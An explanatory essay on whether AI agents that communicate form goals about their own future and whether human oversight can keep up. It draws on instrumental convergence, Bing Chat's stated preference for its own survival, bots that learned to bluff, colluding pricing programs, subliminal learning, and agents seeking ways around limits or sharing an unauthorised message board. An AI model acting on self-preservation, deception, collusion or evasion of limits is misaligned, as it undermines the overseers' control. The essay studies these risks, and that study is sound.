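# Whether AI systems that communicate with each other acquire goals about their future, and whether human oversight can keep pace

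## What counts as a goal, and what counts as keeping up

An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, running in a loop with tools that let it search the web, edit files, run code and send messages. When a company assigns many agents to related work, they send some of those messages to each other, so what an agent does next depends partly on text that no person wrote and perhaps no person read. Groups of agents that communicate this way have formed in laboratories, on public forums and, in July 2026, on a message board that about 1,200 OpenAI agents shared without permission.

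The first question is whether agents that communicate come to hold lasting aims of their own, such as staying in operation or shaping the systems that come after them, or only pursue the tasks and rewards that people gave them. The second is whether a group of agents can act faster than accountable people can notice, understand and reverse a change in the agents' objectives, tools or access. These questions are separate. Trading programs that only followed their orders have acted faster than the people in charge of them could respond, so agents don't need aims of their own to outpace oversight. A single agent with a persistent aim of its own could also be easy to switch off if it acts slowly.

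### How an agent works

Mathematically, a language model is a conditional probability distribution, P(w_{n+1} | w_1 … w_n). The w's are tokens, meaning words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The sequence from w_1 to w_n is the context, the text the model takes as input, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how to generate text by repeatedly drawing a token from the distribution and appending it to the context. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine the distribution. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed and only the context changes, so the model does not learn from a conversation as a person would.

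A surrounding program turns the model into an agent. Tarsney (2025) outlines the process in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*: a person states an objective in ordinary language, the model develops a plan, software carries it out, and the model revises the plan using feedback from the environment. For example, the model writes a line requesting a web search, the program runs the search and pastes the results into the context, and the model can draw on them in its next line. The agent's tools are the kinds of action open to it, such as using a web browser. Its access is the systems, data and credentials it can reach, such as the password to a bank account.

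A run is one agent's work on one task. It ends when the agent submits the task, the budget runs out, or someone stops it. The context is lost when the run ends, so information carries over only if it is saved elsewhere, in a file of notes or a message to another agent, where a later run can read it.

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show how little a model holds apart from its text. When a chatbot is asked to think of an object without naming it, it makes each answer fit the earlier ones without ever settling on an object. A player who gives up and regenerates the last reply a few times will sometimes get different objects, all consistent with the earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a simple remedy is to have the program write the object down at the start, in a note the player cannot see. An agent's aims, like the object, stay steady only if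 something holds them steady.

### Where an aim can sit

The weights are the most durable place for a goal, because every copy of the model and every run starts from them. Training can put a goal there that nobody intended. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a simple game-playing agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to collect keys for their own sake, and where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests. *Institutional AI* (2026) considers a more extreme possibility, a "mesa-optimizer", meaning a model that training has led to pursue an objective of its own. If that objective extended across updates to the weights, the model might have a reason to perform well in training merely to avoid being modified. This argument draws on earlier theory and is not based on an experiment.

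An aim written in the prompt is much easier to find. Anyone with permission can read it, and if the operator deletes it, the next run starts without it.

Notes and messages lie in between. An agent can write "check the backup server first" in a shared file, and a hundred later runs may read and follow that instruction even though no operator gave it. Communication between agents matters most directly here because it can pass an aim from one run to another without changing the weights or prompts. The aim lasts as long as the file exists and the agents that read it follow the instruction.

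The last place a goal might be found is in how a group divides its work. Suppose one agent drafts advertisements, another ranks them by clicks and a third discards the low scorers. The output may drift toward sensational claims though no prompt mentions them, and an investigator who reads the three prompts one at a time could find nothing wrong. Bostrom (2012) anticipated a stronger version of this difficulty in *The Superintelligent Will*. He suggested that advanced software agents might swap memories and download skills from each other, and that an observer might then do better to follow the goals that persist than to count individuals.

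### Four kinds of goal

A household asks an agent to get a dripping tap repaired by Friday. This repair is the assigned objective, meaning the goal set by the prompt, the task or the operator. To arrange a visit, the agent needs to know when someone will be home, so it asks for access to the family calendar. Getting that access is an instrumental goal, one the agent pursues because it helps with another goal. Once the plumber has confirmed the visit, the agent no longer needs the access.

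Now suppose the agent also leaves itself a note to keep looking for a cheaper plumber. The following week, the household starts a new run to order groceries. The agent reads the note and spends part of the run writing to plumbers. Finding a cheaper plumber has become a persistent objective, an aim that still guides action after the task, conversation or run in which it arose has ended. This objective is a nuisance, but it is about plumbing rather than the agent's own future.

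Here, a goal about the future is one that concerns the AI system's own continuation, resources, values or successors, or those of other AI systems. The household's agent would have such a goal if it wrote to its owners to talk them out of switching to a rival product, or slipped its own preferences into the instructions for the agent that will replace it.

Persistence describes how long an aim lasts, while "about the future" describes what the aim concerns, so an agent can have either without the other. If an agent arranging a tap repair postpones a scheduled restart until the plumber has confirmed, it is keeping itself running only to get the tap fixed, and that reason ends once the plumber confirms. Mixed cases like this cause most of the confusion because from outside they look like a survival instinct.

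### The argument that almost any goal favors staying in operation

The idea that an ordinary objective could lead a system to protect itself predates language-model agents. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, guard their goals against modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. Bostrom gave the argument its usual form and its name, instrumental convergence. He defined a convergent instrumental value as something that would raise an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such values. He also claimed that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so intelligence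 alone does not ensure that a system's goals are safe.

An agent whose final goal extends into the future has a reason to preserve itself, even if it places no value on survival as such, because in many scenarios it can make success more likely if it is still around. The same reasoning applies to acquiring resources and to keeping its goals unchanged, since an agent whose goals have changed will stop working toward the old ones. Bostrom thought that keeping goals unchanged was in a sense more basic than survival for software, which can make exact copies of itself. An agent that passes its goal to another agent has served that goal even if it then stops running.

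The argument needs several premises. The system must have goals and choose means to them with some consistency. Tarsney, who models agents as maximizers of expected utility, concedes that this is a substantive assumption. The system must also be able to see that survival or resources would help, and to act on this without sacrificing too much. Bostrom allowed that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to get them or faces rivals of similar power. Finally, the system's goal must concern the future.

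The main reply concerns the last of these. Let p be the chance that the task succeeds if the agent keeps running, and q the chance if someone stops it now. The strength of the agent's instrumental reason to avoid being stopped is p − q. Halfway through the plumbing job, p might be 0.9 and q might be 0.1, so the agent has a considerable reason to carry on. Once the tap is fixed, p and q are equal and the reason is zero. An agent whose objective ends when its run does has no reason, from that objective, to exist next week. The lasting self-preservation that worried Omohundro and Bostrom requires a system that plans over a long horizon.

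This reply is reasonable, but whether it holds depends on how people set up the work. A task like "fix the tap" has an end, while "keep the house in good repair" does not. Notes that reopen an old objective also extend an agent's time horizon from outside. Bostrom also argued that modest goals don't ensure safety. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, as long as checking has no downside for the agent and it has no better option. A budget and a deadline give further checking a downside.

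Thorstad points to a different gap, between power being useful for achieving a goal and agents actually seeking power. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. A companion paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), applies the point to self-preservation. Survival may serve one of an agent's goals and conflict with another, such as respecting people's preferences, so we can't infer what the agent will do without knowing what its goals are and how much weight each has. Thorstad shows that leading arguments fail to establish that AI systems will seek power to a catastrophic degree, but he does not show that they won't. He grants that goals can go wrong in smaller ways.

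Tarsney is more sympathetic. He imagines an agent with randomly generated final goals, with no outcome favored in advance, and asks whether it would more likely than not pursue power. He finds at least some truth in the claim that it would. But in many situations nobody can rank the agent's options by power without knowing its final goals, so the theory makes no prediction. The theory is more useful for agents with a real chance at absolute or near-absolute power. For an agent with no such chance, such as one booking a plumber, the argument gives a fair reason to expect some resistance to interruption during a task and a weak one to expect any interest in what happens afterward.

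### Whether a program can have goals at all

The philosopher Dennett offered a way past the objection that a program has no goals, only code. *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we work from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we ignore the makeup and assume that the thing will do what it was designed to do, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and desire given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. A chess player takes this stance when predicting that a chess computer will not take a knight because that would lose it a rook. For Dennett, predictive success is the only test of whether a system has beliefs and desires. If the intentional stance predicts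 its behavior reliably and in volume, the system really does have them, "whatever its innards" (*Precis of the intentional stance*, 1988).

The test looks too generous, since Dennett himself lists the thermostat among the artifacts for which the strategy works and describes an electrician who protected a water pump by reasoning about where lightning "wants" to go. For a thermostat, though, the design stance works just as well, and talk of desire adds nothing to "it switches off at 20 degrees." A language model is a harder case because nobody can predict its behavior from its design. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* concludes that Dennett's strategy is practically indispensable for evaluating such models by their behavior. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends replacing the question of whether a system "is" an agent with how much sense it makes to treat it as one, given what observers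 know. On that approach, attributing a goal to an agent is justified when it predicts something that the prompt alone would not, such as what the agent does after an obstacle appears or after the operator withdraws the instruction.

Dennett warns that language pushes people into stating desires more exactly than they hold them, as when a diner asks for baked beans and the waiter asks how many. Even among humans, then, what people say they want is an imperfect guide to what they want, and an agent's statement that it wants to survive needs at least as much caution.

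Shanahan and colleagues explain how such announcements come about with no desire behind them. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat reportedly told a user that if it had to choose between the user's survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. The text models learn from is full of characters who say "I" and fear death, and of stories about machines that turn on people to save themselves. When a conversation resembles such a story, the model continues the story. This is role-play, meaning words or acts that fit a character without a stable aim behind them. It is also unclear what the character would be trying to save. Shanahan and colleagues list the hardware, the process serving all current users, the single conversation, or a stored state that someone could restore later, and a model may settle on any of these as the dialogue proceeds.

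They warn that a model role-playing a threatened machine while it controls an email account can do as much harm as one that really wants to survive. They limit the role-play account to base models, which have learned only to predict text, and say it is unclear whether the account still holds after reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards some outputs over others. They cite experiments by Perez and colleagues in which some training of this kind made models express more desire for self-preservation. Developers now train agents heavily in this way, on tasks with a definite success condition, so role-play is a weaker explanation for an agent's behavior in 2026 than it was for Bing Chat's.

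To tell whether a model is making something up, Shanahan and colleagues suggest regenerating its answer many times and seeing how much the answers vary. To expose a deception, they suggest asking in different contexts. We can test an apparent goal in the same ways. If it shows up in two runs out of twenty and vanishes when the story around it changes, role-play is the better description. If it survives changes of wording, setting and character, Dennett would call it a goal, and insisting that it is only a very consistent performance seems to serve no practical purpose.

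### Four questions to put to a case

None of this requires a verdict on what goes on inside a model. Investigators can take four questions to the logs.

1. *Where did the aim come from?* The candidates are the weights, the prompt, notes or messages, and the division of work. An aim that an experimenter wrote into the prompt is no evidence that agents develop aims unprompted.
2. *Did it outlast the task or run?* The agent that postponed a restart for the sake of the tap fails this test. The one that pestered plumbers during a grocery order passes.
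3. *Was it about the system's own future?* Continuation, resources, values and successors count here, for the agent itself or for other AI systems.
4. *Was it pursued at a cost to the assigned objective?* Staying switched on to finish a job is what the job requires. If an agent gives up progress on the job in order to stay switched on, the assigned objective no longer explains what it is doing.

The fourth question best distinguishes between explanations and is the hardest to answer, because most situations never make agents choose between the task and something else. Answering yes to all four would be strong evidence that agents had acquired a goal about their future, but a yes to only the second may just mean that someone forgot to clear a folder.

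### Speed, without reference to motive

How fast a group of agents acts is unrelated to why it acts. Three things can make a group fast: its members take quick steps, many copies of them work at once, and what one discovers spreads to the rest.

Communication can spread one agent's discovery to all the others. Suppose each of 100 agents, working independently, has a 1 percent chance per hour of finding a way around some restriction. The chance that at least one finds it within the hour is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. If the agents cannot communicate, on average one of them will have found it after an hour. If they share a message board, all 100 may be able to use it a step or two after the first discovery.

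On the human side the quantity to measure is the oversight delay, the sum of four times:

oversight delay = time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to intervene

The number of actions that a group takes before anyone stops it is then:

actions before intervention = agents × actions per agent per hour × oversight delay in hours

Suppose 100 agents each take 60 actions an hour, and people need an hour to notice a problem, 30 minutes to diagnose it, 20 minutes to agree on a response and 10 minutes to carry it out. In those two hours, the agents take 100 × 60 × 2 = 12,000 actions. An alarm that cut detection to one minute would reduce the total to 6,100. It could not reduce it further, because people would still need an hour to diagnose the problem, agree on a response and carry it out.

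The formula assumes a constant number of agents. If the group starts at 100 and doubles every hour, the same two hours produce about 26,000 actions. The result also does not measure harm. Most of the 12,000 actions may be file reads, and a single one may send a password to a stranger. Stopping the agents does not recall messages they have sent or cancel credentials they have copied, so reversal can take much longer than intervention.

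The four times also depend on the agents' output. One person who spends ten seconds reading each of 12,000 actions needs more than 33 hours, so a busier group lengthens the time to understand and also takes more actions during that time. Reading the agents' own summaries is quicker, but then the people in charge are relying on the agents' account of their own actions.

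## Trading programs in 2010 and 2012: speed without motives

Computer programs traded shares in fractions of a second long before language models had tools. On 6 May 2010 and 1 August 2012, programs in US markets did serious damage before people could stop them. Nobody suggests that these programs had lasting aims, so any explanation of the damage has to rely on their speed, instructions and interactions.

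### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points, which briefly erased $1 trillion in market value according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Staff at the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the main official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It traces the crash to a sell order in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

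At 2:32 p.m., a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in shares it already owned. The program aimed to keep its sales at 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. This rule makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers.

Many of the first buyers that afternoon were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and avoid holding large positions for long. They soon sold what they had bought, often to each other. The regulators' staffs found that in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but added only about 200 contracts to their combined holdings. Each resale counted as volume, so it raised the sell program's target, which was 9 percent of volume, even though hardly anyone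 was holding on to the contracts. Trading volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day, so the target rose nearly eightfold too.

These programs interacted only through prices and volumes, without sending each other messages, and that was enough to form a feedback loop. The sell program followed its instructions and sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes.

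By 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. Duffy (2010) told the Senate on behalf of the CME, the exchange where the E-mini trades, that the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. Nobody can read a screen, understand it and respond in that time. An automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds. It acts when a chain of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level, would carry the price outside a preset range. During the pause, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not execute any. An auction then set the price at which trading restarted.

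Prices stabilized when trading resumed. The E-mini had fallen 5.1 percent in 13 minutes, and it rose 6.4 percent over the next 23. The pause plausibly caused the recovery, because the timing is close and a pause gives buyers time to return while traders gain nothing by being first. A single case doesn't prove this, though, and the worst of the selling might have been about to end anyway.

The pause applied only to the E-mini. Many individual shares kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. The stock market's own circuit breakers, which halt all trading after a large enough fall, did not operate. SEC chairman Mary Schapiro told Congress that the Dow's fall of 9.16 percent at its lowest point was too small to trigger them.

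### Whether fast traders caused the fall

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), is the most detailed study of the fast traders. They used records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it. In their 2014 version, they concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. When a price is about to move, these traders take the last contracts available at the old price before slower traders can. This brings the price change forward by a few milliseconds in a calm market, but it can deepen a fall that is already under way.

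The version accepted for publication in 2017 is more cautious. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between price changes and the holdings of the 16 most active accounts did not change when prices fell, and they drew no causal conclusion from it. They also found that these accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000. Shortly before the pause, as prices dropped sharply, the same accounts sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier.

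The evidence suggests that the fast traders' programs amplified the crash rather than caused it. Inspecting the programs on 5 May, the day before the crash, would probably not have helped much, because they seem to have followed the same pattern that day; the difference on 6 May was the size of the order they encountered.

Some of the people involved may well have had motives. According to Encyclopedia.pub, US prosecutors charged a trader named Navinder Sarao with fraud and market manipulation in 2015. The charges included using programs to "spoof" the E-mini market just before the crash by placing orders he intended to cancel. The alleged intention to deceive was Sarao's, not his software's.

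### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how SMARS failed. Knight accepted this SEC order as part of a settlement, without admitting or denying the findings.

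The fault began with an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg had counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the eight SMARS servers to prepare for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the switch activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a counter to stop it.

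In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It eventually lost more than $460 million. Its revenue in the previous quarter had been $289 million, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012).

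### Where the 45 minutes went

The SEC did not publish a minute-by-minute account, so any division of Knight's oversight delay into detection, understanding, decision and intervention is an inference.

Knight's senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts when the market opened, so detection took little of the 45 minutes. They could have known earlier, because from about 8:01 a.m. one of Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automated emails that referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them in the hour and a half before trading began or used them afterward to diagnose the problem.

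Understanding the problem probably took Knight the most time. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy and did not display the account's limit. While orders kept going out, the technology team tried to find the fault on the live system. Acting on a wrong diagnosis, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse.

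Knight should have been able to disconnect the system before diagnosing the fault. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) reported that firms can usually use a kill switch in such cases, yet Knight took more than half an hour to stop the trades. It had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, so stopping first and investigating afterward would have been much cheaper, even if the alarm had turned out to be false.

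The engineering blog Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) warns against treating the SEC's order as a post-mortem. The warning is fair because the SEC's aim was to establish that Knight had broken a rule. Its order therefore covers the missing controls thoroughly but gives little detail about how the situation looked to staff that morning. Disconnecting a firm that handled a tenth of US share trading would have seemed drastic to someone who did not yet know how large the problem was.

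### Why limits set in advance worked

An automatic limit can stop trading without waiting for people to understand the problem and decide what to do, because they set the rule beforehand. They choose a quantity that a computer can measure, such as a price move or the size of a position, and the value beyond which trading stops, whatever the cause. The CME's safeguard could be triggered without anyone knowing who was selling or why the price was falling.

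Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected it to any system that could block orders. The final positions came to about $6.65 billion, counting purchases and sales together. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in under a second. At that rate, even a $500 million limit that could block orders would have stopped them in about three and a half minutes. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies.

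After the flash crash, regulators and exchanges added circuit breakers for individual shares. *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'* (Gordon, 2010) describes the first version, which halted trading in an S&P 500 stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. The SEC wanted the pause to attract new buyers and sellers and let them establish a reasonable price. When Knight's orders flooded the market two years later, such breakers halted some of the affected stocks. In a statement quoted by the law firm CMS (2012), Schapiro credited them with limiting the damage. She was judging her own agency's reforms, but it is hard to see how the halts could have made things worse.

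### What the limits cost

A circuit breaker halts trading whether a malfunction or real news caused the price to move. If a company announces that its main product is unsafe, a 10 percent fall in its shares in five minutes may be justified, and the halt then only keeps people from selling. A tighter limit catches failures sooner but causes more false alarms. A hard stop at $2 million on Knight's account might have cut off customers on ordinary mornings.

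People also tend to set limits for failures they have already imagined. Knight had a rule against orders priced more than 9.5 percent away from the market, but the rule did not cover orders that arrived before the opening, and all 212 had. In October 2011, one of its trading desks had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could also send mistaken orders. The counter missing from Power Peg was also a preset limit, and it disappeared during routine maintenance. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the market rules adopted after 2010 proved inadequate on 24 August 2015, when the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from the value of the shares they held.

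Preset rules can also be harsh. After 2010, the SEC had exchanges set in advance how far a trade must be from a reference price before they cancel it. Schapiro refused to cancel more of Knight's trades than those rules allowed. The trade publication Financial Planning reported that she saw no good reason to spread the cost of one firm's technology mistakes across the market. The rules made the outcome predictable, but they left Knight unable to reverse many of the trades its software had made.

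### Where the comparison with language-model agents fails

People supplied every aim these programs had, none of the aims concerned the software's own future, and no program gave up progress on its task to pursue something else. Of the four questions about goals, only the one about persistence has an answer close to yes. Power Peg ran again nine years after Knight had stopped using it, but the code remained only because nobody had deleted it.

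A trading program can do little besides place, change and cancel orders, so an exchange can contain it by controlling orders. When the CME stopped executing trades, the sell program could not look for another way to sell. Other programs carried the selling from futures into shares, but they were following trading strategies that people had designed.

A language-model agent with a web browser and a code editor can take many more actions than a trading program, including writing software to do things its operator never listed. If a limit blocks its task, looking for a way around the limit may be a sensible step toward the assigned objective, and doesn't require the agent to have a goal of its own. It can also tell other agents what it finds, whereas a price can't carry instructions. A cap on spending or on the number of actions will still stop such an agent, provided it can't alter or avoid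 the program that enforces the cap. Choosing what to cap is harder, because an agent can delete a customer database with one command, whereas Knight's problem showed up as a dollar position that grew with every bad trade.

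## Facebook's negotiating bots of 2017: what changes when systems are trained on each other

The trading programs of 2010 and 2012 followed human-written rules that did not change when the programs dealt with each other. In 2017, researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech built bots that changed with practice. Two bots bargained over small piles of objects, and after each conversation the training software adjusted one of them according to how good a deal it had got. When both bots learned at the same time, their wording drifted away from English. Newspapers reported that the bots had invented their own language and that Facebook had shut them down, but the shutdown story is misleading.

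### The bargaining game

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) gave two players the same five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls, and asked them to agree on a split by exchanging messages. Each player had a private list of what the items were worth to them. The whole pile was worth 10 points to each player, and some items had value for both, so they could not both get the full 10. Once a player signaled a deal, each separately recorded who got what. Both scored zero if their records conflicted or if they gave up, which the rules allowed after ten turns.

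The first stage of training was imitation. Lewis and colleagues paid people online to play the game, collected 5,808 conversations and trained a model to predict them word by word. The model wrote fluent English but settled too easily. Against people, it averaged 4.7 points to their 5.8.

The second stage was reinforcement learning. Bot A bargained with bot B, a frozen copy of the imitation model. If A scored above its recent average, the software made the words A had used more likely in future, and if A scored below it, less likely. For the word at position t in a conversation of T words, the size of the push was

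γ^(T − t) × (r − μ)

where r is A's score, μ is the running average, and γ, set at 0.95, gives more weight to words near the end. If A scores 8 when the average is 6, the last word gets a push of 2 and a word ten places earlier gets about 1.2.

### Why the wording drifted from English

English isn't part of that formula. Writing English helped A only because B had learned from people's conversations and stayed fixed. If A wrote nonsense, the two records would probably conflict and A would score zero.

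Lewis and colleagues froze B because, when they let both bots learn, the messages diverged from human language. They give this one sentence and don't trace how it happened, but the training rule suggests the steps:

1. By chance, A sends an odd message, such as one that repeats a word three times.
2. B happens to respond by letting A have three balls, and both score well.
3. The software makes A more likely to repeat words this way and B more likely to respond as it did.
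4. The odd message now works more often, so later rounds strengthen it further.

Such a code can develop without either bot planning it. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, compared the result to the shorthand that groups of people create. In a remark quoted by The Independent, he explained that if he says "the" five times, a listener might take it to mean five copies of an item. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) gives an example of the bots' style, "i i can i i i everything else," which meant roughly "I'll have three, and you have everything else."

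*Deal or No Deal?* contains no such exchange. Its bots learned by negotiating with a partner model that was not being updated, and after every four reinforcement updates they did a round of imitation to keep their English from drifting. Most of the new sentences that Lewis and colleagues checked by hand were fluent.

### Why bots asked for things that were worthless to them

In one conversation, each of two hats was worth 5 points to the bot, while four books and a ball were worth nothing. The bot first offered its human partner the ball in exchange for everything else. When the partner refused, the bot asked for just the hats, and the partner agreed. The bot scored 10 and the person 6. Because the bot had initially claimed the books, it could give them up as if this were a concession.

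People in the original conversations were mostly honest, so a bot that only imitated them would seldom bluff. The bots that bluffed also planned ahead. Before sending a message, they generated ten candidates, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the candidate with the highest expected score. That could be a bluff, even if imitation alone would rarely have produced it. Lewis and colleagues describe this as learning to deceive without any explicit human design. Their description of the tactic is fair, but the aim of a higher score is enough to explain it.

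Another habit shows how closely the bots had adapted to their training partner. They often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counteroffer. In the human data, such openings usually came near the end of a conversation, so the simulated partner tended to accept. Real people found this frustrating. The bots that combined planning with reinforcement learning beat the imitation model 8.3 points to 4.2, but they reached a deal with people only 57 percent of the time, compared with the imitation model's 77 percent.

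### What happened to the bots

A Telegraph headline read, "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language." According to Kahn, the researchers changed the bots' settings because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and the research continued. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own language unfolded* (2017) also reported that the researchers had reprogrammed the bots. The Independent wrote that the company chose to shut down the chats, but it gave the same reason. Georgia Tech's *Facebook AI Researcher Slams 'Irresponsible' Reports About Smart Bot Experiment* (2017) reported that Batra called the coverage irresponsible.

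"Secret" is also the wrong word, since the reward did not depend on whether people could read the messages. An accidental code can still slow oversight, because a supervisor who can't read the systems' messages needs longer to understand a problem, even if neither system is hiding anything.

### Learning in weights and learning in context

Training changed bot A's weights, so its new habits carried over to every later conversation. To remove those habits, the researchers would have had to restore older weights or retrain the bot, because deleting the transcripts would have left the weights unchanged.

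Two deployed agents can also settle on an abbreviation, but their weights don't change, so the abbreviation disappears when their runs end unless one of them saves it. Kahn makes this distinction about early 2026 posts on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, that proposed a private language. The models behind the posts were no longer learning, so the Facebook mechanism could not explain the proposals. He thinks the models were imitating science fiction and human forum posts, and Batra suspects that their training data included news coverage of his own bots.

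A passing convention can become part of the weights if developers save what agents write to each other and train the next model on it. Agents can also communicate during training, as they did on the message boards that appeared during OpenAI's training. A way of communicating that raises the agents' scores can then become a lasting habit.

### Pricing programs that learned to punish undercutting

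If learning together is what produces lasting habits, it should do so even between programs that exchange no messages. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested programs of this kind. Each program set the price of one product in a simulated market and could see only the prices from the previous round. It kept a table estimating the long-run profit from each of 15 prices after each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices. After every round, it updated one entry:

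new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ, set at 0.95, is the weight on future profit. The programs chose prices at random at first, then relied increasingly on their tables. Like a model's weights, the table carries what the program has learned from one round to the next.

Calvano and colleagues measured profit on a scale where 0 percent is what firms make when they compete and 100 percent is what they would make as a monopoly. Two programs averaged 85 percent, three averaged 64 percent and four averaged 56 percent.

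High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. To check, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled and then forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, the program forced to cut its price ended up worse off overall.

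Two control experiments support this reading. Programs with no memory of past prices cannot punish a rival for undercutting them, and they earned only slightly more than they would under competition. When Calvano and colleagues reduced the weight on future profit to 0.35, the gain fell to 16 percent, and the coarse list of allowed prices could account for about 12 of those 16 points. The high prices therefore depended on both memory of past prices and the weight given to future profit, as the economic theory of collusion predicts.

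Pairing the trained programs with new partners cut the gain from 85 percent to about 20, but the gain recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Like the Facebook bots' bargaining tricks, what the programs learned lasted but was suited to a particular partner.

The original learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, although prices began to rise much earlier. That many rounds would take years in a shop that changed its prices every few minutes. The market was also simplified. Regulators can demand a suspect program and test it in a simulated market, which they can't do with a human manager.

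### Preferences carried by unrelated data

The pricing programs learned by watching each other's behavior. Cloud and colleagues found that one language model can also change another through text that appears unrelated to the change, an effect they call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the main experiment. A "teacher" model prompted to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest, training it further and so changing its weights. The student developed the same preference for owls.

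In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) tested the same idea on models that process images as well as text. They trained one teacher to prefer a particular animal and trained a control teacher, from the same base model, on the same pictures without the preference. Both teachers then counted the geometric shapes in a set of images and wrote eight numbers from a range that depended on the count, such as 25 to 49 for four shapes. The two sets of training data differed only in which permitted numbers the teachers had written.

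Students that learned from the panda-preferring teacher chose the panda from six animals 40.4 percent of the time, compared with 30.5 percent for control students. This was the largest effect across several models and animals. When the teachers generated their numbers with more randomness, the panda gap shrank to 1.6 points.

The usual explanation depends on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Giving the teacher a preference shifts its weights slightly, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. Training the student to reproduce those numbers shifts the student's weights too. If part of that shift is in the same direction as the teacher's, the student moves toward the teacher's preference. In a model with different starting weights, learning to reproduce the same numbers may require quite different changes.

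Cloud and colleagues accordingly found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when the models started from independent weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) shows that transfer is much stronger with a shared base model but can still occur without one. In small language models, 97 percent of students from the same model as their teacher ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median rise among them was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19 percent and 0.8 points.

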